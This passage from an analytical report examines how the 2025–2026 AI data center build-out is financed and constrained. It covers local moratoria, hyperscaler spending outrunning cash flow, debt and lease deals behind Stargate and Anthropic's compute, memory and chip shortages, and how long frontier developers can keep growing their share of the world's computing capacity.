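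Some places have refused new projects. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank is building one of OpenAI's sites, has banned future data centers, and the Stargate site in Michigan faces local opposition, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Developers that lost or gave up a site have gone elsewhere. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene and said it would put the capacity in other locations, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner. Local bans therefore mostly move construction, although finding a new site and grid connection takes time. Opponents of the bans have also gone to court, claiming that moratoria are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline listed in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*.

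A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. Pallone wrote in July 2026 that one might be necessary if Congress did not limit the effects of data centers on utility bills, air and water. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow construction. But President Trump could veto a moratorium, and his administration has gone to court to keep the Southaven turbines running. For the next two years, states, counties and judges will probably have more influence on construction than Congress.

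Judge Brown's ruling may already matter to other developers, since at least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas to avoid the grid queue. If other courts agree that a turbine on a trailer needs the same permit as any other, companies that want to copy Colossus will have to apply for one first. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the wait for an air permit is a year or more, even in fast-moving Texas. xAI built the first Colossus in about a third of that time.

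## 2025 to 2026: how the build-out is paid for

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two thirds of that, and real estate and power systems the rest. The biggest buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Together they increased their capital expenditure from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Their businesses generated enough cash to cover this spending through 2025, but not in 2026.

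### Why the totals differ

The market research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Other totals for 2026 are lower. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) totaled the plans that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had announced by October at $720 billion to $740 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion in June. In July, FactSet (2026) expected the five biggest buyers to spend more than $690 billion.

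The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. TrendForce includes Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). These five would have to spend about $230 billion to explain the whole gap between TrendForce and Fitzgerald. That seems high, so TrendForce probably counts more kinds of spending too. FactSet uses fiscal years, and Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ended in June, before the most expensive part of the calendar year.

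Capital expenditure totals also depend on whether they include finance leases. In a finance lease, a company pays in installments for equipment that it uses for most of the equipment's life, so it pays little cash upfront. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $39.4 billion in cash, or about $45 billion with finance leases.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

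### Spending more than the business brings in

Operating cash flow is the cash a company collects from customers minus what it pays to run the business. Subtracting capital expenditure leaves free cash flow, which the company can save, use to repay debt or return to shareholders. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the five companies' capital expenditure was growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter.

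In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. The table shows the third quarter for four of them, in billions of dollars, with figures from Ehsan and two Chinese news reports, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) and *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场* (董).

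| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure in cash | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |

Epoch AI's trend lines projected that free cash flow would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. It actually turned negative at Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet had unusual costs, including a $5.2 billion European Union fine, but its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine. Microsoft's surplus is partly due to suppliers delivering some computing capacity late, which kept its spending below plan.

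The companies can still be profitable despite this spending. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the same quarter, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which is six years at Alphabet, so a server that costs $60,000 today reduces profit by $10,000 a year. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the quarter, a sixth of its capital spending. About $33 billion of that spending went to servers and network equipment. If Alphabet kept buying at that rate, depreciation on this equipment alone would reach about $33 billion a quarter after six years. Sustaining today's profits therefore depends on revenue growing a great deal by then.

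### Debt, shares and leases

The five companies first cut the amount of cash they returned to shareholders. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $13.6 billion buying back their own shares, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier.

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet then turned to outside funding. Amazon took on $115.1 billion of new long-term debt in nine months, and its total long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, after raising $85 billion in equity earlier in the year, according to The Decoder. Both Amazon and Alphabet raised more in the quarter than they needed to cover their shortfalls, so they seem to be preparing for higher spending. Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in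 the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

Companies can also rent data centers that are mostly owned by outside partners. Meta holds a 20% share of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and its partners provide the other $33 billion or so. This keeps most of the cost out of Meta's capital expenditure for now, but commits Meta to paying rent starting in 2028 and 2029.

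Such promises are getting very large. By the end of September, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in other obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun. That is more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) put Alphabet's commitments at more than $800 billion and reported about $51 billion in support for other companies' data centers.

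Van Nieuwerburgh warns that leases, joint ventures and private loans make it harder to see who will lose money if a project fails. The ratings agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). Even that forecast assumes that revenue will grow faster and spending more slowly in 2028.

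### Borrowing against Anthropic's rent

AI developers have far less cash than the companies that supply them. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, and Anthropic did not borrow it directly.

About $34.5 billion of the debt is for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Investors lend the money to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years, and repays the investors from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom then covers most of what the investors are still owed, up to $29 billion.

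Broadcom's guarantee protects $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion that had no guarantee. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. The guarantee accounts for only some of the saving, because the holders of the cheaper debt are also repaid first.

Anthropic's data centers are financed in much the same way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay.

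Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, described capital as the main bottleneck. Both can be right, since small companies may have no Google or Broadcom to guarantee their debts. But these guarantees also make the companies financially dependent on one another. Google is promising to support others' data centers while its own free cash flow is negative. Amazon's profits depend on Anthropic in another way. Amazon reported that its pre-tax income for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of non-operating gains, mostly from its Anthropic stake. If investors lost faith in Anthropic, its suppliers would lose a customer, have to cover debts and have to write down their Anthropic shares at about the same time.

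### Stargate and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They planned to invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, in data centers for OpenAI. By November, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion over eight years for about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. These included Stargate and contracts with several cloud and chip companies.

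Some suppliers were helping OpenAI pay them. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. AMD offered OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. These deals resemble the circular spending that FTC staff had described in the cloud partnerships, but are much larger.

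In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The new plan averages about $120 billion a year, about a third less than the earlier plan's $175 billion. The total fell by more than half, partly because the new plan covers fewer years. Nvidia invested $30 billion instead of signing the $100 billion deal.

OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Much of it was not part of Stargate. At Stargate's main site, in Abilene, the last two buildings are running late. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the full 1.2-gigawatt campus would cost about $49 billion, or about a tenth of the $500 billion that Stargate's founders announced. Work at other sites adds to this, but the program is nearly halfway through its four years and will have to spend much faster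 to reach $500 billion by January 2029.

### The risk of building too little

Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was dramatically riskier than overinvesting, because Google could find other uses for spare servers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He thought a slow company might miss the arrival of AI far more capable than people.

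The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a company will lose 300 if AI succeeds and it lacks the capacity to serve customers, and will waste 100 if it builds capacity that nobody needs. If p is the probability of success, building is the better choice when

p × 300 > (1 − p) × 100

or when p is more than 25%. A manager could therefore expect the boom to end badly and still be right to build.

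The source of the 300 matters. Suppose 100 is new business and 200 is existing business that customers would move to a rival with more capacity. The table shows a company's expected gain or loss if success is 40% likely.

| | Rivals build | Rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds | −20 | +60 |
| The company holds back | −80 | 0 |

Each company does better by 60 if it builds, whatever its rivals do. But if they all build, none takes customers from the others, and each can expect to lose 20. As a group, the companies should build only if success is more than 50% likely. When the chance is between 25% and 50%, building is the sensible choice for each company, but they all end up worse off than if none had built.

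Widespread building can also make a company more cautious. A company with too many chips can rent them out, but it will find few customers if every other company has too many as well. If this raised the cost of unused capacity from 100 to 200, a company would need at least a 40% chance of success before building.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, and they have probably changed. Alphabet was spending about $13 billion a quarter when Pichai made his argument. Search and YouTube could have used a good part of the equipment that money bought, but they would have more trouble using $51 billion worth a quarter.

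For now, customers are using what the companies build. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, it would install more than two million a year, and customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. Jassy agreed that spreading the expense over 25 years would be more convenient, but did not think Amazon had that option.

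Too little capacity also does visible damage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described how Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026 and could take their business elsewhere. Still, some of the demand is less secure than it looks. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet booked. A large part of that presumably comes from OpenAI, which promised in 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and needs investors' money to keep that promise.

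### Too much spending or too little?

In contest theory, rivals spend more than is good for them as a group. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model in which the world should spend vastly more on AI than it does, even though the model includes no race.

In GATE, a single planner divides the world economy's output each year between consumption, ordinary investment, and AI chips and research. More compute allows AI to do more kinds of work, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The planner chooses the split each year to give the average household the most consumption over time, valuing later consumption less.

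In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) calculate that the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, under their model's standard settings. If AI can eventually do most of the world's paid work, getting it a year earlier could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. They then made more cautious assumptions, including a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and investors who would overlook much of the benefit of research to others. Investment in the model fell to about 15% of world output, still some 15 times what companies are spending in 2026.

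There are good reasons to doubt such figures. GATE's standard settings also give economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model lets AI replace people at physical work without robots, and leaves out the years that organizations take to adopt a technology. The technical paper for *GATE* explains that using a single planner avoids arbitrary assumptions about markets, but a single planner also removes the rivalry that contest theory is about. Because the model is so far off about growth after two years, it is weak evidence that investment should have been 50 times higher.

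Contest theory has a different weakness. Its basic model assumes that spending only improves a company's chance of winning a fixed prize, but a data center is also useful to whoever rents it, including customers of the company that comes second. Zhang and colleagues counted buyers' gains and concluded that developers invest too little.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look because they measure different things. If the build-out costs 100, brings the companies 80 in revenue and gives customers 150 in benefits beyond what they pay, shareholders lose 20 but the world as a whole gains 130. If the same systems also cause 200 in damage through accidents or misuse, the world loses 70. GATE leaves out such damage, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge.

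It is too early to tell whether the spending will pay off. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects on productivity so far. Small early effects are also what one would expect in GATE, where investment comes well before the payoff. The commentary *AI Capex Arms Race* estimates that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI capital expenditure. But when spending doubles in a year, much of it goes to data centers that have not opened yet, so the low ratio is partly a result of fast growth. A ratio that low would be much more worrying if it persisted after spending leveled off.

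### Does the build-out slow itself down?

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth in compute would soon slow even if investors remained interested. Because the returns are so uncertain, investors would pay for perhaps ten times more compute, wait to see how well the resulting products sold, and then decide about the next step, rather than risk a thousandfold expansion at once.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time | Example |
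|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none | Google Cloud needs three days' notice or less |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year | Meta took six months to add 10,000 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Colossus took 122 days, an exception |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years | Abilene: two years planned for 1.2 gigawatts |
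| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | machines take 12–18 months to arrive |
| Build a leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | TSMC in Arizona: about 3 years of construction |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year. That estimate depends heavily on the last row, and without that row the added time is closer to eight months, a figure Epoch AI also mentions.

Small delays add up because each step has to wait for the one before. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. Growing 2.2-fold a year, that would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjusted date was around 2035. If the first 2.2-fold increase takes a year and each later one takes four months longer than the last, reaching $1 trillion takes about nine years instead of five, which is close to Epoch AI's date.

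Spending has not slowed so far. The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and all four expect to spend more in 2027. TrendForce has raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would still be slower than the doubling in 2026.

Investors were willing to fund new data centers partly because they could already see that AI was selling. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, mostly on capacity it had already arranged. Suppliers' guarantees also made lenders willing to lend before they had seen results.

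Other evidence fits Epoch AI's argument better. OpenAI reduced its plans, Microsoft received capacity late, and lenders are paying for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Physical growth may also have slowed while spending rose, since Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and other inputs had become more expensive. Epoch AI's forecast was about the compute one developer controls, so growth in capital expenditure alone cannot refute it.

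### The fall sell-off

Investors became less patient in October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29, the day after it reported its cash shortfall. It was their largest one-day drop ever. Amazon's shares fell after it reported results later that day. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to voters' support for limits on data centers. On December 4 the index was slightly below its November 5 close.

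A lower share price makes expansion more expensive. After a 12% fall, a company has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. The big companies announced their spending plans in October, before the worst of the sell-off, so those plans don't show how the companies will respond to it.

The build-out has added less to the US economy than its size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. But Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the build-out has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and money spent on imports does not add to American output. Higher interest rates have also held back other investment, such as housing.

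The stock market boom has had about as much effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model, in which a reversal would have roughly the opposite effect, only faster. Losing 0.6% of GDP would hurt, but much less than the 2008 financial crisis did. Furman's simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI, which he considers small so far and hard to prove.

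### If the money stopped

Computing capacity would keep growing for a while after funding stopped, because data centers take so long to build. One that opens in late 2027 is already under construction, and its owner may have borrowed the money before work began, as Anthropic's five data center projects did. The TPU deal is more exposed to a funding stop, because investors pay in stages and expect to have paid about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by the summer of 2027. They have committed the rest, but a default could leave later equipment without a user.

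In a crash, chips that are already running would mostly stay on. Electricity costs less than a tenth of what AI computers earn, so even if rents fell by four fifths, a bank that had taken over a data center would do better to keep it running. The previous owner's shareholders might lose everything, while companies that still had cash could rent or buy a lot of compute cheaply. The largest developers might therefore keep growing by taking over capacity from weaker ones.

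Orders are harder to predict. Alphabet cannot simply cancel its $924 billion of purchase commitments, though it could try to delay or renegotiate them. Suppliers would probably stop expanding long before those orders ran out. Optical fiber that telephone companies laid before the crash of 2001 was still useful decades later, but Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years. If companies stopped buying for two or three years, a large part of the world's AI hardware would be old when they resumed, and chipmakers would need another two years or more to expand their factories.

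## 2026: chip and memory shortages and slower growth in computing capacity

Growth in the world's computing capacity slowed before investors became nervous in the fall of 2026. Epoch AI found in October that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Part of the 2023 surge came from a one-time switch from Nvidia's A100 chip to the H100, which is more than three times as fast. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold the equivalent of 77,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 a year later. It sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because most buyers had switched to the H100.

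Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out chance. Any slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, 65% more than in the second. Because newer TPUs are faster, the total computing power shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

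Growth in the total stock of chips follows growth in sales with a delay. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, to 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year came to about 13 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock will grow 2.6-fold. Correct estimates of growth made at different times can therefore differ. An older Epoch AI page puts growth in capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and one from November puts it at 2.6-fold over the past year.

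### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much output Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40% of the world's computing capacity.

A model answers a request in two stages. First, it reads the whole prompt at once and caches intermediate results to avoid recalculating them. The speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic. Then the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and every user's cache from memory, so memory speed is the main limit. Kimi's parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 chips can read 576 terabytes a second,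 so fetching the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds, however many users share the rack.

For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the time in milliseconds that a rack needs to serve B users is roughly the larger of these two:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B

One user would get an answer in 0.87 seconds and 100 users would get theirs in 0.92, so serving the other 99 takes little extra time. Above 869 users, arithmetic takes longer than moving data, and adding users no longer increases output. In theory, the rack then produces about 670,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI checked its calculations against 111 test runs and found that chips reach about 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed and only 30% of their maximum memory speed. Its final estimate was about 400,000 tokens a second for a rack of GB200s.

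| Length of prompt | Output of all GB200s and GB300s, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, a typical request | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens, typical for a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens, a long coding session | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40, because the chips must store and reread a larger cache and compare each new token with more earlier ones. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users will accept. At that speed, 500 million tokens a second would support at most 14 million agents working on long tasks at once, or about one for each of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day.

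### Is demand growing faster?

Demand is harder to estimate. Google said it was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both figures had grown roughly tenfold in a year, but both include tokens that models read as well as those they write. Epoch AI also calculated that if all engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily supply that with short prompts, but perhaps not with very long ones.

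The capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows only as fast as the slower of arithmetic (3.4 times a year) and memory speed (4.1 times). If supply were five times demand today, and demand grew tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in about 18 months.

The tenfold figure counts only tokens that Google had the capacity to process, so it doesn't quite measure demand. Google probably achieved the increase with smaller and more efficient models, and perhaps by taking chips away from other work. The comparison therefore shows how much efficiency had to contribute, but little about how many requests went unanswered. Supply also looks better on Epoch AI's newer index of how well chips run models in practice. In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

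Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage. According to Epoch AI, the hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, although older chips normally get cheaper as new ones arrive. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at busy times and rewarded them for working at other times.

Anthropic has also paid heavily for capacity at short notice. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second, according to a company filing reported in TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). About half of that went to short-term commitments, which cost far more than the same computing power under a multi-year contract. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's revenue growth slowed in the same quarter and it returned to an operating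 loss.

### Memory

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. TSMC had been short of packaging capacity since 2023. The memory shortage has spread much further because phones and computers also need memory.

The Kimi calculation shows why AI chips can't use ordinary memory. If a rack's memory were a tenth as fast, moving data would take 8,690 + 5 × B milliseconds, which is always longer than the arithmetic takes. The rack could produce at most 200,000 tokens a second, less than a third of its theoretical maximum, no matter how fast its processors were. Newer chips also carry more memory (20.7 terabytes in a rack of GB300s, compared with 13.4 in a rack of GB200s), so demand for memory rises faster than the number of chips.

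Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory and most ordinary memory. Both use the same basic type of chip, but for high-bandwidth memory the companies have to thin the chips, stack them and run thousands of connections through the stack. One bad chip can ruin the whole stack. Buyers such as Nvidia test each new product for months before they accept it. Micron has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so every gigabyte a factory adds for AI means about three fewer for phones and computers. Building new factories takes years, and memory makers have reason to be cautious because they lost billions of dollars when prices collapsed in 2023.

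AI companies can outbid almost any other buyer for scarce memory. Epoch AI has estimated that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to manufacture, nearly half of it for memory. If memory prices doubled, the chip would cost about $3,000 more to make, which is less than a tenth of its selling price. A $200 phone with $30 worth of memory would cost $30 more to make, or 15% of its price, and the phone's maker has a much thinner profit margin to absorb the increase.

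The market research firm IDC estimates that supply contracts and AI orders have tied up about half of all memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Phones and computers have both become more expensive. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and sales of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%, then fall again in 2027. Phone makers sold 533 million phones for less than $200 in 2025 and may sell only about 180 million in 2027. Part of the rise in the average price comes from selling fewer of these cheap phones, so buyers of expensive phones may see a smaller increase.

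### The next limit: machines and factories

If memory and packaging catch up, processors could run short next. In 2024, the two million H100s that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production lines. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each new year's chips are 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, the number of chips has to grow 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, AI chips would fill those lines between 2029 and 2031 if TSMC did not expand. TSMC's expansion will delay that, but the delay will be shorter because newer AI chips contain more silicon.

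A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build and needs lithography machines from ASML, which relies on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors in its most advanced models. A buyer can pay more to get machines sooner, but this does little to increase the number ASML can deliver next year.

Chipmakers also have to guess how large the market will be when a factory opens. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 40 times as large in four years. A chipmaker that built enough capacity for that growth could go bankrupt if demand fell short, while one that built too little would still sell everything it made at a high price. Chipmakers are therefore likely to build less than AI companies want, whereas Google and Meta reasoned the opposite way and risked building too much.

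### Who uses the chips

A developer's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as the developer can take over chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the largest developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
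|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Among companies that rent their chips, OpenAI has the best-supported figure because it disclosed its data center capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert capacity into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the servers and network. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much work. With 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI could run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to match 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed a mix of chips that follows Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion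 cloud bill gives a similar result, equivalent to 1.64 million H100s.

The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips. OpenAI may also have been wrong. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is separating frontier AI from other work, such as choosing which ads and videos to show people.

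OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold. Because installation takes a few months, only 16 million were probably running, and the two companies used 18% of those. All five developers together used about 38% of the running chips.

### How long the headroom lasts

The rest is headroom, the existing supply that frontier developers can still take over. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year and the world's by a factor of w, a share that starts at s becomes

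share after t years = s × (g/w)^t

In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and grow theirs fourfold a year, while the world's capacity grows threefold. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. The example dates from May, and world capacity now seems to be growing more slowly than threefold a year. The table keeps the developers' growth at fourfold and changes their starting share and the growth rate of world capacity.

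| Starting share | Growth of world capacity | Share doubles after | Share reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 times a year | 2.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 20% | 3 times a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 15% | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 20% | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |

When the headroom runs out depends more on the growth rate of world capacity than on the uncertain starting share. At 2.5-fold growth, most of the headroom would be gone between late 2028 and mid-2029, or sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX were expanding their own frontier work just as fast.

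Taking over existing chips is also harder than the formula implies. According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and other customers have long contracts for much of it. A developer that wants this compute before those contracts end has to pay enough for someone else to give it up.

Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal added at least a quarter to the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, without anyone making new chips. Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive* describes a rent of $1.25 billion a month through 2029. A year's rent is more than twice Anthropic's entire cloud bill for 2025. If the rent covered only Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.70 an hour. If it also covered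 300,000 at Colossus 2, the cost would be about $2.90, close to an ordinary price.

The chips came from another frontier developer, so the deal left the five developers' combined share unchanged. It also showed how a developer that falls behind can recover some of its investment. In the contest model, that possibility encourages every rival to spend more. SpaceX has continued to expand Colossus 2.

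The newest spending figures suggest that both leading developers are still taking a larger share of computing capacity. Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and more efficient chips would bring the growth in its computing capacity to about 3.5-fold. Spending is a less reliable guide to computing capacity than power is, because some of the extra money went on higher rents.

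Both companies have had the income to support this. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). But Anthropic has made $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, and nearly as much as Alphabet has committed to spend on purchases.

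Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers can grow only as fast as total production. If the world's spending on chips stayed flat after 2026 and each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, total computing capacity would still grow about 1.8-fold in 2027, 1.6-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2029, ignoring chips that wear out.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

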